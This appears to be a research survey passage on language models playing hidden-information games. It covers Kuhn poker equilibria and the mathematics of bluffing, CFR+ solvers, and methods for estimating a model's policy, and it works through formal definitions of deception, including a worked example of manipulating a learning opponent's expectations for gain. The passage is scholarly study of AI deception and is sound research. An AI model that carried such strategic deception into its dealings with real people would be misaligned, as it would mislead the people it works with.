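# Language models in games with hidden information: policies, deception and anticipation

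## Games with hidden information, and why bluffing can be optimal

In a game with hidden information, at least one player cannot see everything that matters to the outcome, such as an opponent's card, a secret role, or the lowest price the other side would accept. Poker is the standard example, and it is usually contrasted with chess, where both players see the whole board. Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* traces the study of two-person poker to a chapter in Émile Borel's 1938 book on games of chance and to John von Neumann's analysis in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book he wrote with Oskar Morgenstern.

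Researchers now use the same kind of game to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, which learn from very large amounts of text. A model that plays poker, or a party game with secret roles such as Werewolf, has to infer hidden information from what the other players do. It also has to consider what its own moves reveal to them, and it can sometimes gain by misleading them. It is hard to judge by eye how well a model does this, because even a good poker player sometimes folds the better hand and bets the worse one. Game theory provides a standard for judging play, which is exact in the smallest games.

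### Hidden cards and unknown payoffs

These games are non-cooperative, meaning that no outside authority enforces agreements, so players keep a promise only as long as doing so benefits them. They are also sequential, meaning that players take turns and later movers see at least some of what came before. Many of them, including poker, are zero-sum, so one player's gain is another's loss.

Economists distinguish between imperfect and incomplete information. A game has imperfect information when the players know the rules and the stakes but have not seen some earlier move. Dealing the cards counts as a move, made by chance. A game has incomplete information when a player does not know part of the game itself, such as what the others stand to gain or which actions they can take. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, made this distinction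 in a footnote and warned readers not to confuse the two. His example of incomplete information is two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs.

Games of incomplete information had been hard to analyze because they involve an endless regress of beliefs. The price a firm should charge depends on what it believes about its rival's profits, what it believes the rival believes about the firm's profits, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before the game that gives each player a *type*, which consists of their costs, resources and knowledge. Players see only their own type, but they all know the odds. This treats an unknown payoff as the result of an unseen chance move, which turns a game of incomplete information into one of complete but imperfect information.

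The conversion works only if everyone starts from the same odds. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* call that assumption "a matter of faith" that nobody can prove. In a card game, players can work out the odds by counting the deck. Negotiators usually have no such shared starting point, and without one, no calculation can determine what a player should believe about the other side.

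Papers on language models often use "incomplete" and "imperfect" interchangeably, as do poker specialists. For example, the 2007 paper that introduced the main algorithm for solving poker-like games has "incomplete information" in its title. Harsanyi's conversion makes this mostly harmless, and the term *hidden information* covers both cases.

### A poker game with three cards

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) describes a version of poker small enough that Kuhn could compute every optimal strategy. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip into the pot as an ante and draws a card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the ante. After a check, the second player can also check, which ends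 the hand, or bet, in which case the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player therefore wins or loses two chips if someone calls a bet, and one chip otherwise.

The game has six possible deals, each with four points at which a player may have to decide, so there are 24 decision points. But a player who holds the queen and faces a bet cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. All the situations that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move form one *information set*. *Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection* (Metzner and Zwillinger, 2020) counts 12 information sets in this game.

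A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each legal action at every information set, including those that never come up in a particular match. *Mixed play* is choosing between actions at random with set probabilities. A *belief* is a probability distribution over what is hidden. The *posterior* is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after the moves seen so far. It always depends on an assumption about the opponent's policy, because a bet from someone who never bluffs is stronger evidence of a good hand than the same bet from a habitual bluffer. The *best response* is the action or policy that earns the most against a given belief or opponent policy.

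A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, following an equilibrium policy guarantees a player an expected payoff per hand of at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent. This guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players.

Ganzfried (2021), in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games*, defines a policy's *exploitability* as the value of the game minus what the policy earns against a best response. Papers differ on the details, so their numbers are not always comparable. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, measure exploitability for a set of policies, averaging what each player could gain by switching to a best response.

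### The equilibria of Kuhn poker

Kuhn found that the second player has exactly one equilibrium policy, while the first player has infinitely many, each determined by a single number *a* between 0 and 1/3.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player's opening move: probability of betting | *a* | 0 | 3*a* |
| First player after a check and a bet: probability of calling | 0 | *a* + 1/3 | 1 |
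| Second player after a check: probability of betting | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player after a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

A player facing a bet folds the jack, which cannot win a showdown, and calls with the king, which cannot lose one. Betting the queen is pointless because the opponent will fold the jack and call with the king.

The bets with the jack are *bluffs*: the player acts with a weak private position as a strong one would. Their frequency follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the first player holds the queen, has checked, and now faces a bet. Before the bet, the second player was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. The second player bets the jack a third of the time and the king always, so

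P(jack | check, bet) = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4.

Calling with the queen wins two chips with probability 1/4 and loses two with probability 3/4, an average of −1. Folding loses the one-chip ante, so the first player does equally well either way. If the second player bluffed more than a third of the time, the probability of a jack would rise above 1/4 and the first player should always call. If the second player bluffed less often, the first player should always fold.

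The first player's calls likewise leave the second player indifferent between bluffing with a jack and checking it. In every equilibrium, the first player calls this bluff two thirds of the time, averaged over queens and kings. The bluff therefore wins one chip with probability 1/3 and loses two with probability 2/3, for an average of −1, and checking the jack also loses one chip. Neither player can improve, because each mixes in proportions that leave the other indifferent.

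These proportions depend on the size of the bet relative to the pot. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* finds that when a player bets one unit into a pot of N, the opponent should call a potential bluff with probability N/(1 + N). Its formula for the bettor gives one bluff for every 1 + N strong bets. In Kuhn poker the pot holds two chips when a player bets, so the opponent should call two thirds of the time and the bettor should bluff once for every three strong bets. Adding cards does not change this ratio. In Ganzfried's solution for a version with hands spread evenly over a continuous scale from worst to best, the first player bets the top third of hands and the bottom ninth. After a check, the second player bets the top half and the bottom sixth, so both players make three strong bets for every bluff.

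With so many possible hands, a player doesn't need to randomize when bluffing. They can bluff every time with their worst hands, because the random deal already makes the bluffs unpredictable. The older poker model of von Neumann and Morgenstern has an equilibrium of this form, in which the first player bets high and low hands and checks middling ones. Norman, in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, shows that this equilibrium disappears when the first player can choose among many bet sizes, and finds another in which the player bluffs at random with low hands.

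What the first player expects to earn can be worked out card by card against the second player's equilibrium policy:

- With the jack, every sensible line loses one chip on average.
- With the queen, the first player checks. Against the king this loses one chip, and against the jack it gains 1/3 on average, because the occasional bluff takes back part of the profit. The average is −1/3.
- With the king, betting and checking both earn 7/6.

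The three cards are equally likely, so the first player's average result per hand is the mean of −1, −1/3 and 7/6, which is −1/18 of a chip. This result doesn't depend on *a*, because changing *a* only changes how often the first player chooses between actions that earn the same on average. The first player therefore loses an average of one chip to the second player every eighteen hands. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to the first player having to take the initiative.

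### What it costs never to bluff

Suppose the second player stops bluffing but keeps the rest of the policy. A bet after a check now always means the king. A first player with the queen can therefore check and fold to any bet, losing one chip to the king and winning one from the jack at the showdown. This raises the queen's average result from −1/3 of a chip to 0. Since the first player holds the queen in a third of hands, their overall average rises by 1/9 of a chip per hand, from −1/18 to +1/18.

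A second player who never bluffs cannot make up for it by calling more or less often. If we remove from Kuhn's payoff matrix every policy that bets the jack after a check, the remaining game is worth +1/18 to the first player. The first player can secure that amount by betting every king and a third of the jacks, and by checking the queen and folding it to any bet. Against a perfect opponent, never bluffing therefore lowers the second player's expected result from +1/18 to −1/18 at best. The exploitability of such a policy is at least 1/9 of a chip per hand by Ganzfried's definition. By the averaged definition of Li and colleagues, the same mistake counts as 1/18 when the policy is paired with an equilibrium first player.

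At equilibrium, bluffing with the jack earns exactly as much as checking, so the benefit of bluffing comes from the player's other hands. Because the second player sometimes bets the jack, a first player with the queen cannot safely fold to a bet, and some of the second player's kings win two chips instead of one. People usually explain bluffs by the pots they win when the opponent folds. Metzner and Zwillinger explain the first player's bluffs this way, noting that an opponent with the queen may take the jack for a king and fold. That explanation is correct but leaves out the benefit to the other hands.

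A second player who never bluffs still wins an average of 1/18 per hand against an opponent who plays a fixed equilibrium policy, because bluffing and not bluffing with the jack have the same expected value. A tester therefore cannot detect the flaw from winnings against such an opponent, and has to examine the player's policy directly or use an opponent who exploits the failure to bluff.

The first player, by contrast, can play optimally without bluffing. With *a* = 0, the first player never bets at the start, even with the king, and calls with the queen a third of the time. This policy has zero exploitability. A player who makes no strong bets needs no bluffs to disguise them, and the first player can still profit from the king by calling when the second player bets. The second player can't do the same, because checking the king after a check ends the hand. Holding back a strong card this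 way is called a trap, or "underbidding" in Kuhn's term. Ganzfried counts both traps and bluffs as deceptive elements of the equilibrium, but whether they are deception depends on the definition, since an opponent who computes the 1/4 above has a perfectly accurate belief.

So whether never bluffing is an error depends on the player's seat and the size of the bet. Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes. When the bet is strictly between one and two times the ante, the first player never bluffs in equilibrium, but the second player still does. When the bet is exactly twice the ante, neither player bluffs in Kuhn's solution, and the game is even.

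Because Kuhn poker has a range of equilibria, distance from any single one is an unreliable way to score a player. Metzner and Zwillinger solved the game with the game-theory software Gambit and got *a* = 0, while *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on a poker program that learns to exploit weak opponents, uses *a* = 1/3 as its reference. With the king, the first policy never opens with a bet and the second always does. A player could therefore match one policy perfectly and be as far as possible from the other at that information set, yet have no weakness. Exploitability avoids this problem because it is zero for both policies.

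### How CFR+ finds an equilibrium

Kuhn needed only algebra, but for larger games researchers use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) or its faster successor CFR+, which approach equilibrium by repeatedly reducing regret at each information set. An action's regret is how much more it would have earned than the current policy did. The program starts with an arbitrary policy for each player, such as choosing every legal action with equal probability, and walks through the game tree. At each information set it computes what every action would earn, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead the game there. It adds each action's regret to a running total, and on the next pass it plays each action in proportion to its positive total. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, states that in two-player zero-sum games the average of the policies over all passes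 is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium.

In Kuhn poker, this procedure produces bluffing without anyone programming it in. At first, the first player acts at random and so calls half the time. If the second player holds the jack after a check, betting therefore earns −1/2 on average, while checking earns −1. The regret for not betting is positive, so the program begins to bet the jack. Once it bets every jack and every king, the first player does better by calling with a queen than by folding it. When those calls become frequent, the bluff often loses two chips instead of the one lost by checking, and the total regret for not betting falls again. The bluffing frequency swings back and forth, but its average settles at 1/3.

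Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, made a small change to how CFR keeps its running totals. In plain CFR, an action that does badly for a long time builds up a large negative total and takes many passes to recover if circumstances change. CFR+ immediately resets every negative total to zero. It also gives later passes more weight in the average, so the poor early policies count for less. In a one-card poker game, CFR+ reached a given low exploitability in less than a tenth of the passes that plain CFR needed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the error of plain CFR is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passes, while that of CFR+ is in practice inversely proportional to the number itself. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many passes with CFR and about twice as many with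 CFR+.

Some newer methods are faster than CFR+. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, beat it in every game they tried with a variant that gives less weight to old regrets. Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the update rules and found a variant with the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 test games. CFR+ is still a common benchmark. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, ran it on five small games to obtain a reference policy that loses at most 0.013% of the largest payoff to a perfect opponent. They used that policy to compute the posterior and the best response at each decision, and used these to score three language models.

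### Superhuman poker programs

The same family of algorithms let computers surpass the best human poker players. The first large success was two-player limit Texas hold'em, a game played in casinos in which the size of each bet is fixed. It has about 3.16 × 10^17 states, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* credits CFR+ with enabling Michael Bowling and colleagues to essentially solve it in 2015. "Essentially" means that a perfect opponent could still win from their program, but on average less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand) per hand.

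No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, is far too large to treat the same way. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at the two-player version. Libratus computed a "blueprint" for the whole game in advance and worked out the details during play. In January 2017 it played four specialists over 20 days and 120,000 hands, and beat each of them. Carnegie Mellon University, where its makers worked, put the overall margin at 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100). Its techniques used no records of human play and no expert knowledge of poker.

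A later program, Pluribus, defeated professionals in six-player no-limit hold'em, even though with six players an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees at least breaking even on average and the convergence proof for CFR does not apply.

The methods behind these programs are general, but each finished policy is specific to one game. Ganzfried points out that Libratus and DeepStack, another two-player program, assumed that everyone starts a hand with 200 big blinds, and that Pluribus assumed 100. Real players' stacks change from hand to hand, and the developers would have had to repeat an enormous computation for every other starting stack size.

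A language model plays without that preparation. It reads the rules, its cards and the moves so far in a prompt, then writes its next move as text. Its training data very likely included poker manuals and perhaps Kuhn's solution, but usually nobody has run a solver on the game for it. Specialised programs showed years ago that computers can bluff at the right frequency. Tests of language models measure whether a general system can do so in a game that nobody has prepared it for.

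## What it means for a language model to generate a policy

A solver such as CFR+ produces a table with a probability for every legal action at every information set, whereas a language model produces text. To compare the two, researchers have to decide what counts as the model's policy, and they have done this in three ways. Some ask the model for one move at a time and treat the distributions of its replies in all situations as the policy. Others have it write a strategy in words before the game, which the same model or another one then follows, and others have it write a computer program that plays the game.

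### One decision, three ways

At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the second player bluffs a third of the time when they hold the jack and the first player has checked.

In move-by-move play, the prompt gives the rules, the model's card and the opponent's check, and the model replies "bet" or "check". The model's policy is the probability of each possible reply to this prompt and to the prompt for every other information set. A single reply reveals very little about the policy, because an optimal player sometimes bets and sometimes checks in the same situation.

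Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, use the term "policy generation" for the task of writing a strategy before play. In their benchmark, which includes Kuhn poker, a model writes its strategy under headings such as "Opening Principles". A second model, the same one for every strategy, then reads the text at each turn and chooses the move. A strategy for Kuhn poker might include the instruction "With the jack after a check, bet one time in three", but the second model has to choose a single move each time. If it always checks, the player never bluffs in that position, even though the text describes optimal play.

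A program can contain the rule `"bet" if random() < 1/3 else "check"`. The computer's random number generator then determines whether the program bets or checks, and no language model takes part in the game.

Machine learning papers also use "policy" in a narrower sense. Liu, Sun and Li (2024), in *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games*, treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, so the policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token. A model has such a policy whenever it writes anything, including a program. Game-theoretic scores apply to the policy over bets and checks, which is the same as the policy over tokens only when the model replies with a single token, without reasoning first.

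### Estimating a policy from replies

The most direct way to measure a move-by-move policy is to send the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and count the replies. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) does this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick one of two sides, and one player wins if the picks match and the other if they differ. When a model chooses each side half the time, the 95% margin of error for one decision is about nine percentage points for the three commercial models and 4.5 for the three open-weight ones. Halving the margin takes four times as many replies. Measuring a bluffing rate of one third to within five percentage points, at the same confidence level, takes about 340 replies for each information set.

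Token probabilities can replace some of this sampling. If the model answers in one word and the tester has access to its probabilities, a single pass shows how likely "bet" is. Kingston and colleagues recorded the move that each model made and, in a separate pass, the probability it gave to every legal move. This shortcut fails for a model that reasons before it answers, because its probability of betting is an average over everything it might have written first:

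P(bet) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(bet | reasoning).

Nobody can list all the possible reasoning texts, so the tester has to go back to sampling.

If the tester uses complete matches instead, the opponent affects which decisions the model faces. Suppose a model plays 1,000 hands of Kuhn poker in the second seat. Against an equilibrium opponent who never opens with a bet, it will hold the jack after a check about 333 times. If the opponent instead opens with a bet on every king and a third of the jacks, which is also an equilibrium policy, this falls to about 167 times. Against an opponent who always bets, it never happens, so the match gives no evidence about this bluff.

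Games without dice or cards make it harder to tell whether a model's play responds to the situation. Kingston and colleagues ran 60 combinations of model, game and opponent without randomness in the models' replies. In 14 of them, the model saw only one prompt per seat for any given set of legal moves, so the researchers could not check this. To test rare positions, they ran extra hands with scripted opening moves.

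### How temperature changes the policy

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called *temperature* (T) controls how the software turns scores into probabilities. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score / T), so the probabilities become more even as T rises. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

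Suppose that at temperature 1 a model holding the jack bluffs by betting a third of the time, so the odds are two to one in favor of checking. At temperature T, those odds become 2^(1/T) to one. If the rest of the model's policy stays at equilibrium, its exploitability in chips per hand is a third of the distance between its bluffing rate and 1/3.

| Temperature | Probability of bluffing | Exploitability (chips per hand) |
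|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.101 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 |

Every row uses the same model and the same scores. Temperature 0 turns the optimal mix into a policy of never bluffing. If the scores had slightly favored betting, the policy at temperature 0 would have been to always bluff, which costs 2/9 of a chip per hand. Repeating the prompt doesn't recover the mix, because the model gives the same reply every time.

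Researchers still often use temperature 0 because it makes experiments easy to reproduce, and it does less harm where equilibrium play is deterministic, as when a player holding the king faces a bet. But a test at temperature 0 cannot show that a model is unable to mix. When Kingston and colleagues repeated their experiment at temperature 0.2, some of their findings about fixed replies changed considerably.

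### Deciding to randomize and being able to

Raising the temperature does not reliably produce the right mix either. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. At temperature 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction was affecting its answers. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

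The model's scores explain the failure. On some of the tasks, the best answer's score exceeded the runner-up's by more than 14. With a gap of 14, a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allowed a maximum of 2. Working through a sampling procedure step by step didn't fix the problem, because the procedure needs a random number and the model's choices were not random. When asked for an integer from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. In all three families of small open models that Jang and colleagues compared, the assistant version was further from the target distributions than the raw version.

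A player who never bluffs may not have worked out that it should sometimes bluff, or it may have worked out how often to bluff and been unable to do so at that rate. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the second kind of failure in matching pennies, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the correct proportions and then did not follow them.

Testers can separate the two by not requiring the model to randomize on its own. They can ask for probabilities instead of a move, as Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) do for poker in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, where they compare the stated probabilities with a solver's. Testers can also supply the randomness. *Do Language Models Mix?* gives models access to a random number generator, and also has a separate task in which they state their strategy.

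Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, went further by drawing a random move for the model. In the game, each player has seven horses of different speeds and races one unused horse per round, and choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before each choice, the software privately offered each model a randomly drawn horse, which it could use or ignore. Of the five models, all from 2025, the weaker ones mostly ignored the offer, while the stronger ones followed it more often when the prompt stated that random choice was the equilibrium. The stronger models may have been following a hint more than showing strategic insight. The measure also counts a model as not randomizing if it ignores the offer and randomizes in its own way.

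Prompts can blur the distinction between deciding to randomize and producing random choices. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has a model write a random-looking string and use it to select a move in rock-paper-scissors. The prompt also tells the model to play the equilibrium mix and warns that opponents will exploit patterns. The method therefore helps the model produce random choices, but the instruction to randomize comes from the prompt.

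In an actual game, the opponent sees only the moves, so a player who knows the right proportions but cannot produce them is as exploitable as one who doesn't know them. The two problems need different remedies, though. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) notes that letting a model write and run Python code can reduce its bias when it samples, but a random number generator doesn't help a player who sees no reason to bluff.

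### A result describes a model in an interface

Kingston and colleagues test what they call an *agent*, which consists of a language model, its prompts, the software that serves it, and the parser that converts its reply into a legal move. Changing any of these can change the policy.

A model's policy can depend on how the prompt is written. Under one version of a prompt, OLMo-2-13B made the same move at every comparable decision in Kuhn poker, whatever its card or the betting. Under an earlier version, this was true of at most 37% of its decisions, depending on the opponent. Mistral-Nemo, a model of similar size, changed in the opposite direction, so the two models would have been ranked differently under each version. Reversing the order in which the prompt listed the legal moves changed between 19% and 27% of the decisions of the three models tested.

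A prompt also determines which situations a model can tell apart. If it leaves out part of the betting history, two information sets may produce identical text, and the model must play them the same way. Adding a record of earlier hands lets the model distinguish between hands with the same card and betting, which it must do to adapt to its opponent. Because the prompt then differs from hand to hand, the model may vary its play even at temperature 0. Kingston and colleagues compared three levels of memory: none, a running summary, and a summary with a transcript of recent hands.

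The parser matters most when a model gives an invalid reply. In the benchmark of Shen and colleagues, a player whose move is illegal or unreadable loses the match, so a formatting error is as damaging as a strategic blunder. Other test software prompts the model again or substitutes a default move, which then becomes part of the policy.

### What a tester can check

| | Move by move | Written strategy | Program |
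|---|---|---|---|
| Source of randomness | The model's own sampling | The model that follows the text | A random number generator |
| What others can read before play | Nothing | The text, which may be ambiguous | The exact rule |
| Exploitability in a small game | Estimated from replies | Estimated from replies of the model that follows the text | Computed exactly, if the code gives its probabilities |

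Estimates of exploitability are also biased upward, so with few samples a good policy tends to look worse than it is. If one third is the unexploitable rate of bluffing, a model that bluffs at exactly that rate might still show 28% or 38% in a sample of its replies. A solver that treats either figure as the true rate will find something to exploit.

To test a written strategy, Shen and colleagues have a language model attack it. In each of ten rounds, the model plays four matches against the strategy, which stays fixed, and then rewrites its own strategy based on the results. They measure robustness by the fixed strategy's lowest score. A low score indicates a weakness, unless it was due to bad luck in so few matches. But a strategy with a high score could still have a weakness that the attacker missed and a perfect opponent might find.

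A program that plays an equilibrium loses nothing when the opponent reads it, because the equilibrium guarantee already holds against an opponent who knows the policy. The opponent learns that the program bets a third of the time when it holds a jack, but not whether it will bet in this hand. If the program is flawed, an opponent who reads it learns how to beat it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma study

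*Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, AAMAS 2025) is an early example of the move from single actions to complete strategies. It uses the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, in each round, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the cooperator gets none. The only hidden information is the opponent's plan, including its move in the current round.

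Earlier researchers had usually asked models for one action at a time, and the models could miss simple patterns, such as an opponent who copied their last move. Willis and colleagues instead had GPT-4o describe a whole strategy in words and then rewrite it in Python. They used three kinds of prompt, and with each they asked for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The first prompt explained the game directly, the second added a round of self-criticism and revision, and the third presented the game as a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation. Many of the resulting programs included working code to detect short patterns in the opponent's play.

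The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds. Under the direct prompt, cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points per round against each other, and aggressive ones averaged 1.81. Aggression was the best choice against an aggressive opponent, since cooperative strategies scored only 1.55. When the prompt instead had GPT-4o criticize and revise its strategies first, aggressive strategies scored 2.20 against each other and cooperative ones scored 2.53 against them, so aggression was no longer the best choice against any of the three types.

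*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the study, adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and random errors that reversed 10% of moves. Under the direct prompt, these errors reduced the average score of Claude's cooperative strategies against each other from 2.99 to 2.07, while the average for GPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell only to 2.62.

Having the programs in advance let the researchers inspect them for safety and check in a trial tournament that the aggressive ones defected more. But the model under test did not always produce its programs alone. GPT-4o translated Claude's strategies into code as well as its own, and the researchers fixed bugs by hand when the intention was clear and otherwise replaced the strategy. The game is also among the most studied in the social sciences, and many of the cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat,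 a well-known rule that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The study shows that models of that generation could write complete, working strategies, but it gives no evidence about bluffing because neither player has a private card to misrepresent.

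## How deception and anticipation are defined and measured

In Kuhn poker, a second player who bets with the jack after a check is bluffing, but researchers disagree about whether the bet deceives anyone, and some leave the question open. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

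In a working definition that fits most tests of language models, deception means causing or maintaining a false belief in another player because doing so benefits the deceiver. Anticipation means choosing an action based on what others know, will infer or will do next. Both terms refer to beliefs, which testers cannot see and have to infer from moves, messages and answers to questions.

### One bluff under different definitions

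Suppose the first player holds the queen and has checked, and the second player bets with the jack. Both follow an equilibrium and both know it. The bet lowers the first player's probability that the opponent holds the jack from 1/2 to 1/4.

The bet is not a lie, because a bet is not a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives four conditions for the most common definition of lying: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, drops the condition about intent and counts a statement as a lie whenever its accepted meaning contradicts what the speaker believes.

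Sobel defines deception separately, by its effect on beliefs. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Formally, the belief after the message has to be a mixture:

belief after the message = p × (belief after the other message) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth), with p < 1.

The other message must lead to a belief that gives the truth some probability. The bluff meets this definition. In equilibrium, the second player always bets with a king, so a check would have revealed the jack. After the bet, the first player's belief is a mixture with weight 1/4 on certainty of a jack and 3/4 on certainty of a king, so p = 1/4. Sobel concludes that mixed equilibria of zero-sum games are typically deceptive when one player has private information, even if the other player's beliefs are rational.

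*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines play as non-deceptive if it follows a fixed mixed strategy that everyone knows. By this definition, a player who randomizes in this way is unpredictable but not deceptive, so equilibrium bluffing does not count as deception.

A third definition, which Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues published in 2023, includes intent. They work with causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events, decisions and payoffs affect one another. As Starace and colleagues summarize it, one player deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold:

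- The deceiver intentionally causes the other player's decision.
- The other player believes the proposition, and it is false.
- The deceiver does not believe it.

Intent and belief are both defined here by behavior, so assessing them doesn't require examining the player's internal states. A player believes that its opponent has the king if it acts as it would after seeing that the opponent has the king, and would act differently after seeing that the opponent doesn't. A player intends an effect if the effect was its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether some other policy would have been just as good if the effect were guaranteed.

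Neither test gives a clear answer for the equilibrium bluff. A first player holding the queen would always fold if they saw that the opponent had the king, and always call if they saw the jack. At equilibrium, the first player calls between a third and two thirds of the time, which matches neither belief, although any single fold looks like belief in the king. The test for intent has a similar problem, because betting the jack and checking it already earn the same at equilibrium.

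The definitions also disagree about other cases. Suppose the players may talk, and the second player says "I have the king" whatever the card.

| Definition | Bluffing at a rate the opponent knows | Bluffing against someone who expects no bluffs | Always claiming the king, as the opponent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (Sobel) | No | No | Yes, when the claim is false |
| Deception (Sobel) | Yes | Yes | No |
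| Deception (Ward and colleagues) | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Deception (Ahmadi and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |

A player who bluffs at a known rate therefore deceives the opponent if we judge a single hand, but not if we judge the whole policy. In the hand with the jack, the bet moves the opponent's belief away from the truth. Over many hands, the opponent's belief matches the actual rate, since one in four of these bets comes from a jack. Judging the policy seems more useful for testing language models, because otherwise a solver's output would count as deceptive and competent poker would be evidence of a tendency to mislead.

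Oddly, though, judging the policy makes a habitual liar honest as long as everyone knows about the habit. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, discusses this puzzle and quotes Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis, who accept a similar conclusion about a predator that imitates its prey's mating signal. They think the signal seems deceptive but is not.

All three definitions count a bluff as deception when the opponent expects no bluffs, because that opponent is wrongly certain that the model holds a king and folds. To establish deception, a tester therefore has to know what the opponent believed as well as how often the model bluffed.

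### Shaping an opponent's expectations

Ahmadi and colleagues focus mainly on deception that takes time, such as a pool shark playing badly until somebody agrees to play for money. In their model, two players choose moves at the same time over many rounds. Neither has a private card, so only their next moves are hidden. The opponent assumes that past moves predict future ones, and in each round plays whatever would have earned the most against all the other player's moves so far.

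The *deception bonus* is the most that any sequence of moves can earn against this opponent, minus what the best fixed, publicly announced mix of moves would earn. One example is matching pennies with an added option. The deceiver wins a point if the two players' choices differ and loses one if they match. The opponent can also sit out, which gives the deceiver nothing and the opponent a tiny gain, say 0.01 points.

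With an announced mix, the deceiver can't earn more than zero. The opponent sits out if the mix is even, and picks the more frequent side if it is clearly uneven. But suppose the deceiver makes no announcement and alternates, starting with tails:

| Round | Deceiver's past heads and tails | Opponent plays | Deceiver plays | Deceiver's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | Heads (by default) | Tails | 1 |
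| 2 | 0 and 1 | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | Sits out | Tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | Sits out | Tails | 0 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | Tails | Heads | 1 |

From round 3 on, each odd round creates an expectation of tails without giving up any points, and the next round exploits it. After ten rounds the deceiver has 6 points. No other sequence does better, so the deception bonus is 6. Some other games have no deception bonus. For example, if one of the opponent's moves is best whatever the deceiver does, the opponent will always play it, and the deceiver can't change that.

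Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best deception is NP-hard, even if the goal is only to get within a constant factor of the best total, or within T^α points of it over T rounds, for any α between 0 and 1. No known method can therefore do it efficiently in all large games. The result holds even for zero-sum games. In one of their constructions, with only five moves, the opponent is fooled only after 12,900 rounds of exact preparation. Small games are manageable because this opponent reacts only to how often each move has occurred, so with three moves and 25 rounds, a program has to consider only about 3,300 combinations of counts.

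To measure how much a player typically gains from deception, 500 games with random payoffs between −1 and 1 were generated for each setting. The average bonus was consistently low in games where both players could gain, and much larger in zero-sum games. In zero-sum games, it also grew with the number of moves. In both kinds of game, it rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

These results apply when the opponent never becomes suspicious and the deceiver knows exactly how that opponent learns. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work on learning rules that allow no bonus. Whether a positive bonus exists therefore depends on both the game and the opponent. A language model that fails to collect it may have missed the opportunity or may not know how its opponent learns.

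### Recording deception in conversation

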